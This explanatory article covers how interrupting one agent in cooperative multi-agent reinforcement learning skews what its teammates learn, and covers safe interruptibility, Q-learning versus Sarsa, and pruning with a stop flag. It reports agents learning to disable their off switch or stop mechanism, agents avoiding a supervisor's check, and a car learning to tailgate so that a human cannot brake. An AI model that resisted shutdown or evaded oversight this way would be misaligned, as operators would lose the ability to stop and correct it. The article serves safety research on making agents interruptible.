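# How stopping one agent affects what its teammates learn from a shared reward

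## What does it mean to stop one agent in a team that is learning?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, learn by trial and error in a common environment. In its cooperative form, every agent receives the same numerical feedback, called the shared reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. Sometimes an outside event, such as an operator pressing a button, a safety system taking over the controls or a motor failing, stops one agent while the others continue. The shared reward then changes for every agent, including those whose own behaviour has not changed, and this can alter what they learn.

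*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a small task in which two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team loses 1 point on each step, except that it gains 5 on a step when a robot touches a button. An episode (one complete run of the task) ends early once the robots have touched both buttons. Each robot perceives only its own position. Suppose robot A needs 4 steps to reach its button and robot B needs 6 to reach the other. The team then receives −1, −1, −1, 5, −1 and 5, a total of 6.

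If robot B is switched off at the start, robot A still walks the same 4 steps to the same button, but then waits until time runs out, and the total is −14. A's feedback is 20 points lower even though A did nothing differently, and A's observations don't show why.

### Values, policies and advantages

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard concepts, starting with a single agent. A state s is a full description of the situation, here the positions of the robots and buttons. An action a is one of the available moves. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

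G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 two steps from now counts as 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the best-known method for estimating them, corrects one entry in a table after each step:

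Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is −1, the best next value is 4, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the fresh estimate is 2.6 and the entry moves to 2.06. If the same step had earned a reward of 5 because a partner touched its button, the fresh estimate would have been 8.6 and the entry would have moved to 2.66. A partner's action or failure to act affects the update through the reward r and the next state s′.

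Policy gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. If ψ stands for the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, the simplest such method (REINFORCE) makes this update at step t:

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable, and the return G sets how far to move. Returns vary a lot from run to run, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. The difference is an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average. Actor-critic methods train a second estimator, the critic, to supply V.

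If robot A's baseline comes from many normal runs (with γ = 1 for simplicity), each of A's four moves towards the button gets an estimated advantage of −20 in the run where B is off. The update makes all four moves less likely, even though none of them was a mistake.

### One reward for several agents

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At every step each agent i picks an action aᵢ, and together these form the joint action **a** = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each next state and the reward R(s, **a**) that every agent receives. Agents do not see the state, so each acts on the history hᵢ of its own past observations and actions, and its policy has the form πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). The formulas above carry over with histories in place of states.

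*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) compares two basic ways for such agents to keep Q-values. A joint-action learner sees everyone's actions and stores a value for each combination, Q(s, **a**). An independent learner stores values for its own actions only, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent learning is popular because joint tables grow quickly with the size of the team. With five moves per robot, two robots have 25 combinations in each state and ten robots have almost ten million. The weakness of independent learning is that the same entry can receive very different rewards for reasons the table doesn't record.

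The credit assignment problem is working out who or what was responsible for a reward. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) divides it into a temporal part (which earlier actions led to the reward) and a structural part (which agent's actions did). It also lists assumptions of existing methods, including a fixed set of agents and a stable link between an action in a given state and its outcome. Stopping an agent violates both assumptions. For example, Robot A's walk to the button is worth 6 on one day and −14 on the next.

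### The three parts of a stop

The usual formal description dates from 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, split a stop, or in their word an interruption, into three parts. An initiation function I(h) says whether a stop may begin after history h, for instance because someone has pressed a button or because the robot is close to a cliff. The stop rate θ is the probability that the stop then takes effect. A stop policy, written μ here, says what the agent does instead, which may be "do nothing" or "step back from the edge". The probability that the agent carries out action a is therefore

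θ I(h) μ(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose a robot's own policy picks "forward" with probability 0.9 and "stay" with probability 0.1. The button is down, the stop policy is "stay", and θ is 0.5. The robot then moves forward with probability 0.45 and stays with probability 0.55.

The stop rate, θ, is the chance that pressing the button works, not how often a human presses it, and it is part of the agent's design. A designer might want presses to fail sometimes during training because an agent that always halts in a certain situation never tries anything else there and cannot learn what the alternatives are worth. Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise towards 1 over time, so that in the end the button works.

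El Mhamdi and colleagues give every agent its own three parts and let stops occur independently. If m agents each face a possible stop that takes effect with probability θ, the probability that at least one is stopped is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ. At θ = 0.1, this is 41% of steps for five agents and 65% for ten, so a team can often have an agent stopped even when each agent is rarely stopped. They also consider a stop flag, which signals to all learners that some agent was stopped at this step but does not identify which one.

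The initiation function can also depend on the teammates. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob's car behind. Adam takes over and brakes when his car is going fast, unless Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. The way Bob's car drives therefore affects when Adam interrupts his own car.

### How long a stop lasts

Those three parts leave out how a stop ends. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), which studies a single unmanned aircraft, adds a termination function that gives the probability that the supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps. A stop's duration matters for credit because it determines how much of the later reward the stop can affect.

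The shortest way to stop an agent is to override it for one step. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains teams in which an extra learning component can, at any step, pick one agent and replace its action, while the others' actions go through as planned. The agent may regain control on the next step, but possibly in a worse state than it would otherwise have reached.

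A temporary absence lasts longer and ends with the agent's return, as when a firefighting robot leaves to recharge. The return can itself be hazardous. Conrad and colleagues' aircraft keeps a running memory of recent observations, and during an override that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres its policy did not choose. Overrides raised the risk of collision after the policy regained control, and the best of three redesigned memories cut those collisions by 74%.

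A crashed agent does not recover within the episode. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each agent either crashes at the start or keeps working to the end. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) lets a fault occur partway through, with a probability that depends on the state and the time. After the fault, the agent can no longer move, communicate or perceive. Training software still has to fill the crashed agent's slot, commonly with a placeholder called an absorbing state.

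An agent that is removed permanently stays absent in later episodes, which makes the team a different one. Saleh Abadi and Soh judge that temporary absence complicates the assumption of a fixed team, whereas permanent turnover violates it.

People who run AI agents have reasons to want the whole range of ways to stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build increasingly severe interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination, and make it possible to redirect one agent without ending the whole workflow. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also calls for safe ways to resume, in case a stop proves unwarranted.

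### Chosen and executed actions

When an agent is stopped, the action it executes differs from the one its policy chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) presents a general model of this difference. Whoever trains the agent must decide which of the two actions to record in the training data.

Suppose robot B's policy chose "left", a stop made it stay, and the team received −1. If B records "left, −1", it changes its value for moving left even though it never moved. Recording "stay, −1" would be accurate. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes both options and notes a problem with the accurate record. Methods that learn only from their current policy's own choices, as policy gradient methods typically do, would be learning from an action that policy did not choose. Q-learning does not have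 this problem. Another option is to record the chosen action and add a penalty whenever a safety system replaces it, but in a team with one shared reward, that penalty would reach every member. Conrad and colleagues, who use a policy gradient method, set the advantage to zero at overridden steps, so that the policy gets neither credit nor blame for them, but still use those steps to train the critic.

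These changes correct the records of the agent that stopped, but its teammates have a different problem. Robot A executed the action it chose, so its record is accurate but lacks the fact that explains the reward. If A is a joint-action learner, logging B's executed action solves this, because the −1 is then correctly recorded under "B stayed". An independent learner can't use this fix because it doesn't record B's actions.

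### Two targets

Orseau and Armstrong introduced their subject with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more incentive to stay inside, which they call a bias. A bias is a departure from a correct value, but the correct value of working outside could be either the 1 in the task description or the average of 0.5 that the robot earns if humans keep shutting it down in the rain. By the second value, the robot is right to stay inside.

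In their example, an agent can take action b for a reward of 0.9 and stay in its current state, or take action a for a reward of 1 and move to a second state. There, a gives a reward of 1 again, but a stop would force an action that gives 0. With γ = 0.5 and no stops, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b is worth 1.8. Once θ reaches 0.5, the plan of always taking a is worth at most 1.75, so b is the better choice.

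For a team, the uninterrupted target is the set of values that teammates would learn if nobody were ever stopped. The interrupted target is the set of values that are correct for a team whose members will keep being stopped. In the earlier example, suppose robot A has just touched its button at step 4. If B is working, the remaining reward is −1 + 5 = 4 whatever A does. If B is off, standing still to the end brings −16, and walking to B's button, say 9 steps away, brings −3. If B is off in one episode out of four, standing still is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 16 = −1 on average, and walking on is worth 2.25. The correct value for standing still is therefore −1 under the interrupted target and 4 under the uninterrupted target, a difference of 5 points.

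Zhao and colleagues trained robots on their button task both with and without crashes. Robots trained without crashes, using a standard team method called QMIX, did well until one of them crashed in testing. The other then touched the nearer button and wandered around. When robots had trained with crashes, the remaining robot went on to the second button. The layout was fixed and the task was very small, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that values can be fully correct by the uninterrupted target and still leave a team unable to finish the task after a crash.

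Both targets are somewhat less definite than they look in the arithmetic. The best policy for one agent depends on what its teammates do, and a team may have several stable ways of working together. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask whether stops change the individual learning updates, rather than requiring the final policy to be optimal. Under some learning rules, stops provably do not change these updates. The interrupted target varies with the rate and pattern of stops. Mguni and colleagues train teams against faults placed where they do the most damage, with a penalty for placing each fault. When the penalty is close to zero, the team becomes very cautious, which suits a team under constant attack better than one with an occasional dead battery.

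The target a designer should choose depends mostly on why the stops happen and whether they will continue after training. If a supervisor takes the wheel during training to keep a car on the road but will not be there afterwards, the car should not learn to rely on being rescued. The uninterrupted target is also the natural choice when stops serve as oversight, since an agent that has learned that stops reduce its reward has a reason to avoid them. Hardware faults, however, will continue after training, and a team that has learned as if they never occur is badly prepared for them.

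Langlois and Everitt tested single agents on two small tasks. In the first, an agent could disable its own off switch. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which search directly for policies with a high total reward, disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. None of the four algorithms tested got both tasks right, because each either accounted for changes to the agent's actions in both tasks or ignored them in both.

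If Q-learning records the chosen action in the whisky task instead of the executed one, the drunken stumbling becomes part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid it. A designer can therefore decide which causes of stops the agent learns to avoid by choosing which action to record for each. This works for the agent whose action was changed, but an independent teammate's chosen and executed actions are the same. An operator's pauses and a partner's dead batteries therefore both affect the teammate's rewards, and it needs another signal to tell them apart.

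## Can a stop change which action a teammate prefers?

A stop can change a teammate's rewards without changing its behaviour. If an agent always picks its highest-valued action, only the order of its action values affects its choice, so lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change what it does. Three small examples show when a stop changes that order.

Each example lasts one step. Agent A is an independent learner that chooses between working (a = 1) and idling (a = 0). Agent B always chooses to work (b = 1), but an operator sometimes stops it, and then it does nothing (b = 0). Both agents receive the shared reward R(a, b), and A sees neither B's action nor the stop. Because there is no next state, the Q-learning update shrinks to

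Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

and each entry moves towards the average reward that follows the action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the general result. As long as the other agents keep their policies fixed, a learner faces an ordinary single-agent task in which the reward for each action is an average over what the others might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. For agent A, that means

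Q(a) = P(b = 1 | a) R(a, 1) + P(b = 0 | a) R(a, 0)

### Separate jobs

Suppose A's work adds 2 to the team reward and B's work adds 3, whatever the other agent does, so that R = 2a + 3b. Without stops, A's values are 5 for working and 3 for idling. If the operator stops B at random with probability 0.4, B contributes 1.8 on average instead of 3, and A's values fall to 3.8 and 1.8. Working is still worth 2 more than idling, so A keeps working.

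In *All learning is local*, Chang, Ho and Kaelbling describe whole teams in this way, treating an agent's reward as the agent's own contribution plus a changing amount from everyone and everything else. They built a learner that estimates the two parts separately and tried it on a 5 × 5 grid. Its reward estimates were all about 4 too low, so a move worth 20 appeared to be worth about 16. It still learned to act well, because adding the same constant to every reward did not change which actions were best.

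For policy gradient methods, the same is true on average. Adding a constant c to every return adds c ∇ log π(a) to the update, and this term averages to zero over the policy's own actions because their probabilities always sum to 1. A single run in which B was stopped may still make A's actions less likely, but these changes cancel out over many runs.

Random stops make the reward noisier. B contributes either 3 or 0, which adds a variance of 3² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.16, or a standard deviation of about 1.5. If A tries each action once, there is a 24% chance that it gets 2 for working (B stopped) and 3 for idling (B not stopped), and so wrongly ranks idling above working. After ten tries of each action, the chance of ranking them wrongly is about 0.1%.

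The noise is a bigger problem when A's own contribution is small. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, each of A's values keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.34, however long training lasts. That hardly matters when working is worth 2 more than idling. If working were worth only 0.2 more and A kept trying both actions, A would rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

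With policy gradients, too, other agents' contributions to a shared reward add variance to each agent's update and slow its learning, according to *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A critic that takes the other agents' actions as input removes much of this variance, according to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Difference rewards are designed to subtract the others' contributions directly.

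### Triggered stop

Suppose the reward is the same, but the operator stops B with probability 0.8 when A works and never when A idles. A's work still adds 2, but it reduces B's average contribution by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A's values are 2.6 for working and 3 for idling, so A learns to idle.

A stop lowers the shared reward by 3 and A's work raises it by 2, so A prefers idling once the probability of a stop when A works minus the probability when A idles exceeds 2/3. The overall frequency of stops doesn't affect this preference. If the operator stopped B with probability 0.9 when A works and 0.4 when A idles, stops would be more common than before, but A would value working at 2.3 and idling at 1.8 and would keep working.

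Automatic safety systems could easily produce this pattern. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) describes shields, programs that check whether a group of agents' actions are safe and replace any unsafe action with a default such as staying put. If A and B are both about to enter a narrow corridor, a shield might hold B back, but if A waits, B can go through. So A's choice determines whether B is stopped, even though the shield never changes A's action.

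Over several steps, the connection can be less direct. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might reduce interference with its own actions. It can avoid actions that trigger an override immediately, or steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for example by hiding from its supervisor. They prove that Q-learning gives an agent no incentive to avoid its own overrides in either way. The proof doesn't cover B's stops, which reach A as ordinary changes in its rewards and next states, so A may still learn to avoid them.

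### Joint job

In the third example the stops are random again, but the job needs both agents. The team earns 4 if A and B both work and nothing if A works alone. If A idles, the team earns 1 whatever B does. In symbols, R = 4ab + (1 − a).

Without stops, working is worth 4 to A and idling is worth 1. If the operator stops B with probability 0.8, working is worth 0.8 and idling is still worth 1, so A switches to idling. The two values are equal at a stop rate of 0.75.

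That rate is high, but it would be lower if the team lost points whenever A worked without B. With a loss of c points, the preference would flip at a stop rate of 3 / (4 + c), which is 0.3 for a loss of 6 and 0.1 for a loss of 26.

A flip can also sustain itself. Once A idles, the team earns 1 whether or not B works, so if B is also learning, it no longer has a reason to work. A then has even less reason to resume work.

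Random exploration has been known since the 1990s to have the same effect as stops. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which two agents each have three actions. The first two actions earn 10 if both agents pick the same one, but if one agent picks the first and the other picks the second, the reward can be −100. The third action is safe and earns at most 2. While a partner picks at random, each of the first two actions averages −30, and the agents almost always settle on the safe one.

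This is now called relative overgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) calculate when the preferred action changes in a similar game, where the agents earn 3 if both choose action A, lose 6 if only one does, and otherwise get 0. A becomes the worse choice for an agent when its partner chooses A less than 40% of the time. If the partner always tried to choose A, but an operator stopped it and substituted another action more than 60% of the time, A would also be the worse choice.

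*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives three possible reasons why an action starts to produce different results: a teammate has changed its policy, a teammate is exploring, or the environment is random. A stop is a fourth, and an independent learner can't tell these causes apart. However, designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on, while stops may continue indefinitely. A partner's random exploration also doesn't depend on what A is doing at that moment, so this research is a good guide to the joint job but not to the triggered stop.

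### When the order changes

One formula covers all three examples. Let p(a) be the probability that the operator stops B when A takes action a, and let L(a) = R(a, 1) − R(a, 0) be what the team loses if that happens. Then

Q(a) = R(a, 1) − p(a) L(a)

The first term is the value of the action without stops, and the second is the average loss from stops. A's preference depends on the gap between the values of working and idling. Stops change that gap only if the average loss differs between the two actions.

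| Example | Gap without stops | Average loss if A works | Average loss if A idles | Gap with stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Triggered stop | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Joint job | 3 | 3.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

If stops are random, p is the same for both actions. If rewards are additive, meaning that each agent's contribution doesn't depend on what the other does, L is the same for both actions. When both conditions hold, all of A's values shift by the same amount, so their order cannot change. When either fails, the gap between the two actions' values usually changes, but the order flips only if the originally preferred action's average loss exceeds the other's by more than the original gap.

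Stops can also make a teammate switch from idling to working. Suppose the team gets a reward of 4 if at least one agent does a job, but the fuel A uses when it works subtracts 1. If B always does the job, A should idle, because the team then gets 4 instead of 3. If B is stopped at random with probability θ, the team gets 4(1 − θ) on average when A idles and always gets 3 when A works, so A learns to work once θ passes 0.25. A then acts as a backup, much as the robots trained with crashes learned to walk on to the second button.

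In longer tasks, random stops can change which action A prefers, even when the rewards on each step are additive, if A's action determines how many chances B has to contribute. If a task never ends, losing an average of 1.2 on every step lowers all of A's values by 1.2 / (1 − γ), which is 12 at γ = 0.9, so their order doesn't change. But suppose A can either end the episode now for a bonus of 2 or let it run for one more step, in which B can earn another 3. Without stops, A should let it run. If the operator stops B at random 40% of the time, the extra step is worth only 1.8 on average, so A should end the episode.

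The shift must also stay constant during training. When Chang and colleagues trained ten ordinary Q-learners on a summed reward, about half of them found the best policy early. Their performance dropped sharply once the others caught up and began adding to the reward.

### Which changes are mistakes?

Under the uninterrupted target, working is the better choice in all three examples, so the changes in preference in the triggered-stop and joint-job examples are errors. In the separate-jobs example, A's values are 1.2 too low, but it still makes the right choice.

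If the operator keeps stopping B in the same way, the values A learns under the interrupted target are correct in all three examples. Both flips are also correct, so A would be wrong to keep working in those cases.

The team loses more when A idles after the stops have ended than when A works while they continue. If A has learned to idle and the stops then end for good, the team loses 2 per step in the triggered-stop example and 3 in the joint-job example. If the stops continue and A keeps working anyway, the team loses only 0.4 and 0.2. These last two losses are small because the stop probabilities in the examples are just past the flip points. If B were certain to be stopped whenever A worked, each would be 1.

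*Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) shows agents adapting to their teammates' unreliability in this way. The researchers trained agents for 1,000 episodes on a congestion task, in which the result depends heavily on how everyone's actions combine. During training, each agent took a random action 10% of the time. The researchers then froze the policies and varied the share of agents acting at random. The team did best when that share was close to 10%, and worse when every agent followed its learned policy. The agents had plainly learned policies suited to a team in which some members act at random, though the randomness came from exploration rather than stops.

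### Two cars on a narrow road

Agents that learn from the interrupted target can come to prefer behaviour that nobody would want. In an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, Bob's self-driving car follows Adam's on a narrow road. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to a car in front. Without interruptions, both cars learn to drive as fast as they can while keeping a large distance.

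Adam's frequent braking slows both cars down, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind. Bob's car therefore does better by tailgating, even though it gets a small penalty for it.

This is a triggered stop. Bob's car learns, like agent A, and Adam's car gets stopped, like agent B. Keeping a safe distance corresponds to working. It is the better action in itself, but it leads to stops that lose more reward than it gains. A larger penalty for tailgating would prevent the flip, but a designer would need to know how often Adam brakes and how much time is lost at each stop to set it.

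The cars have separate rewards, so the problem does not require a shared reward. It is enough that stopping one agent affects another's reward. With a shared reward, the incentive to tailgate could be stronger, because the feedback to Bob's car would include the time both cars lose.

Bob's car has learned correctly by the interrupted target, since tailgating does get it to its destination sooner. But if it snows and Adam's car is going too fast to take the next bend safely, Adam can't brake because Bob's car is too close. The reward doesn't account for snow, and Adam was allowed to take over so that he could deal with situations the designers had left out. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could deliberately teach Bob's car something dangerous by choosing when to brake. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, an article from the researchers' university,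 EPFL, mentions that the second car could instead learn to drive too slowly.

The example is a thought experiment, but it explains why methods designed for a single agent are not enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the problem would remain even if each car's learning algorithm ignored that car's own interruptions. Bob never interrupts his car, so its algorithm would have nothing to ignore.

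## Which learning rules keep stops out of teammates' values?

Q-learning keeps an agent's own stops out of the values it learns, but not its teammates' stops. To protect a whole team, a designer has to give each learner either the actions its teammates executed or a flag that shows when an operator stopped someone.

### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever stop it again. If humans keep stopping the agent while it learns and the stops end at some late point, the agent should from then on collect nearly as much reward as the best possible policy would from the same point. The gap should shrink to zero the longer the agent has trained. This must hold for any trigger and any stop policy, for at least one schedule in which the stop rate θ rises to 1.

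Besides limiting which actions the agent tries, stops can distort what it learns from them, and this depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa both move Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but they use different next actions to estimate that value:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent executes next

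In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, with γ = 0.5, an agent takes action a, earns 1 and arrives in a state where a stop may force it to take b. Without further stops, a is worth 2 there and b is worth 1. Q-learning's new estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whether or not a stop follows. Sarsa's is 2 if the agent is not stopped and 1.5 if a stop forces b. At a stop rate of 0.5, Sarsa's estimates average at most 1.75, so the Sarsa agent prefers to stay away from that state and get 1.8.

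Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The changed version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action a′ in its update from the agent's own policy instead of using the executed action. They leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly, such as policy gradients, can be made safely interruptible.

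*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning methods that use neural networks. The agent had to cross a grid through a cell where, half the time, a stop held it until the episode ended while it lost 1 point per step. It could disable the stops by taking a longer route over a button. The agent learned to use the button when trained with A2C, a policy gradient method, but not when trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning.

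Rainbow passed this test only because the researchers changed its code to record the executed action instead of the chosen one. They also limited each update to one step of reward. Many Q-learning systems add up the rewards from several executed steps before using estimated values, and those steps may include stops. With three steps per update, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky that made its later actions random, so it was no longer ignoring changes to its own actions.

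The effect of stops on learned values depends on whether the update assumes that the agent's own policy will choose the next action or that a stop may replace it. It doesn't depend on whether the method is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy, whereas Sarsa and A2C are on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt show that their on-policy "virtual Sarsa", which uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, converges to the same values as Q-learning. Their proof covers any change to an agent's actions, even one that depends on its whole policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

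An agent that ignores stops can lose reward. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, agents could do a task in a simulation or in reality, and could earn 1 extra point in either by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If an agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked how its policy behaved in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real run and the agent received a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, agents using Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and had their runs aborted. Agents using ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that ignored the supervisor were preferable, because their behaviour made the flaw obvious.

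In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison instead suggest moving a stopped agent into a simulation where it appears to keep working and earning reward. This would correct the stopped agent's records, but its teammates would still be in the real world and would not receive the reward from its work.

### A definition for several learners

Safe interruptibility compares an agent with the best possible policy, but in a team that policy depends on what the other agents do. Agents that keep adapting to each other may also never settle on a policy, even in very small games.

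El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by what happens at each update. It has two conditions:

1. There is a schedule in which the stop rate θ rises to 1 while the team still tries every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new set of Q-values does not depend on θ:

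P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)

Here, a is the action the learner stores its values under, which is the joint action of all agents for a joint-action learner and only the learner's own action for an independent learner.

A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which published the paper, asked whether either definition implies the other, and neither does. An agent that explores but never updates its table meets both of the new conditions without learning anything. An agent that uses ordinary Sarsa for a million steps and Safe Sarsa from then on will eventually act optimally, but it violates the second condition during those first steps.

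A learning rule is neutral if its update formula doesn't contain θ and the data it uses doesn't depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the current Q-values. Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary Sarsa also uses the next executed action, which a stop may have changed, so it isn't neutral, but Safe Sarsa is.

### How much exploration the guarantee needs

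In the worst case, an operator tries to stop every agent at every step. The team can then try a joint action that no agent currently prefers only if all m agents avoid being stopped and explore at the same time. If each agent avoids being stopped with probability 1 − θ and explores with probability ε, the chance of this is proportional to εᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ. The team will try that joint action infinitely often only if these chances sum to infinity over training.

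El Mhamdi and colleagues give two schedules for this. One of them depends on the time t:

εₜ = c / log t and θₜ = 1 − c′ / log t

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The sum is infinite because the logarithm grows so slowly, but the stop button also takes a long time to become reliable. With c′ = 1, the stop rate reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.95 only after 485 million.

The other schedule depends on n, the number of times the team has visited a state. In its published form, ε is c / n^(1/m) and θ is 1 − c′ / n^(1/m). These formulas reduce exploration too quickly, because the chance of trying an unpopular joint action is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. For two agents with two actions each and both constants equal to 1, the expected number of tries over an endless run is about 0.4. Replacing n^(1/m) with n^(1/(2m)) fixes this by making the chance proportional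 to 1/n, which has an infinite sum. For one agent, this gives the square-root schedule that Orseau and Armstrong used.

Operators rarely try to stop everyone at every step, so El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice. One reviewer asked for experiments showing how much faster, but the paper has none.

### Learners that see every action

Joint-action learners satisfy both conditions with any neutral rule, as long as the team explores enough. The proof relies on a stop affecting the environment only by changing which actions the agents execute, so for a given state and executed joint action, the probabilities of each reward and next state are the same with or without a stop. A joint-action learner stores each result under the executed joint action, so stops can't change the values it learns there.

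If A is a joint-action learner, it keeps separate values for working on the joint job with B and without B. Even if the operator stops B 80% of the time, these values converge to the correct 4 and 0, compared with 1 for idling. The stops only change how often A updates each value.

However, A still has to choose an action without knowing whether B will work. If A goes by the highest value in its table, it chooses to work. If it weights the values by how often B has worked so far, working is worth only 0.8, so A idles, as an independent learner would. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting other agents' behaviour makes an agent's choices depend on stops again. They suggest extending the second condition to everything a policy uses to choose an action.

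### Why independent learners fail

A neutral rule isn't enough for independent learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents, *a* and *b*, each pick 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their picks match. The operator tries to stop both agents at every step. A stop forces *a* to play 0 and *b* to play 1.

Suppose b currently prefers 1, and with probability ε it explores by picking 0 or 1 at random. When a plays 0, it earns a reward only if b also plays 0. For that, b must escape the stop, explore and pick 0, which has a probability of

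(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without stops, 5% at a stop rate of 0.5 and 1% at a stop rate of 0.9. If a's value for playing 0 is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.55 after a match and 0.45 otherwise. The probability of each value depends on θ, which violates the second condition.

If this continues, the agents learn to mismatch. At a high stop rate, b nearly always plays 1, so a learns to prefer 1. Meanwhile, a nearly always plays 0, so b learns to prefer 0. If the stops then ended, a would play 1, b would play 0, and they would earn nothing until they relearned the game.

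### Pruning

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this with a stop flag, which every agent receives at the end of a step, before it updates its values. If the operator stopped any agent during that step, all the agents leave the step out of their training data. The researchers prove that independent learners satisfy both conditions if they prune steps this way, use a neutral rule and explore enough.

The proof depends on a lemma that, for a given state and action by the learner, each reward and next state is as likely in the pruned data as it would be if stops never happened. This holds because every teammate followed its own policy in the steps that remain, and the environment responds to the same actions in the same way. A NIPS reviewer questioned one part of the proof, where the probability that nobody was stopped is not conditioned on the joint action. That part is valid in the full version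 of the paper, because the next term is the probability of the joint action given that nobody was stopped.

In the joint job, pruning removes every step on which the operator stopped B. A's value for working returns to 4 and its value for idling stays at 1, so A works. Pruning also corrects A's values under the triggered stop, where the operator stops B 80% of the time when A works and never when A idles. A discards most of the steps on which it worked, but the steps it keeps have the correct reward, so its values return to 5 and 3.

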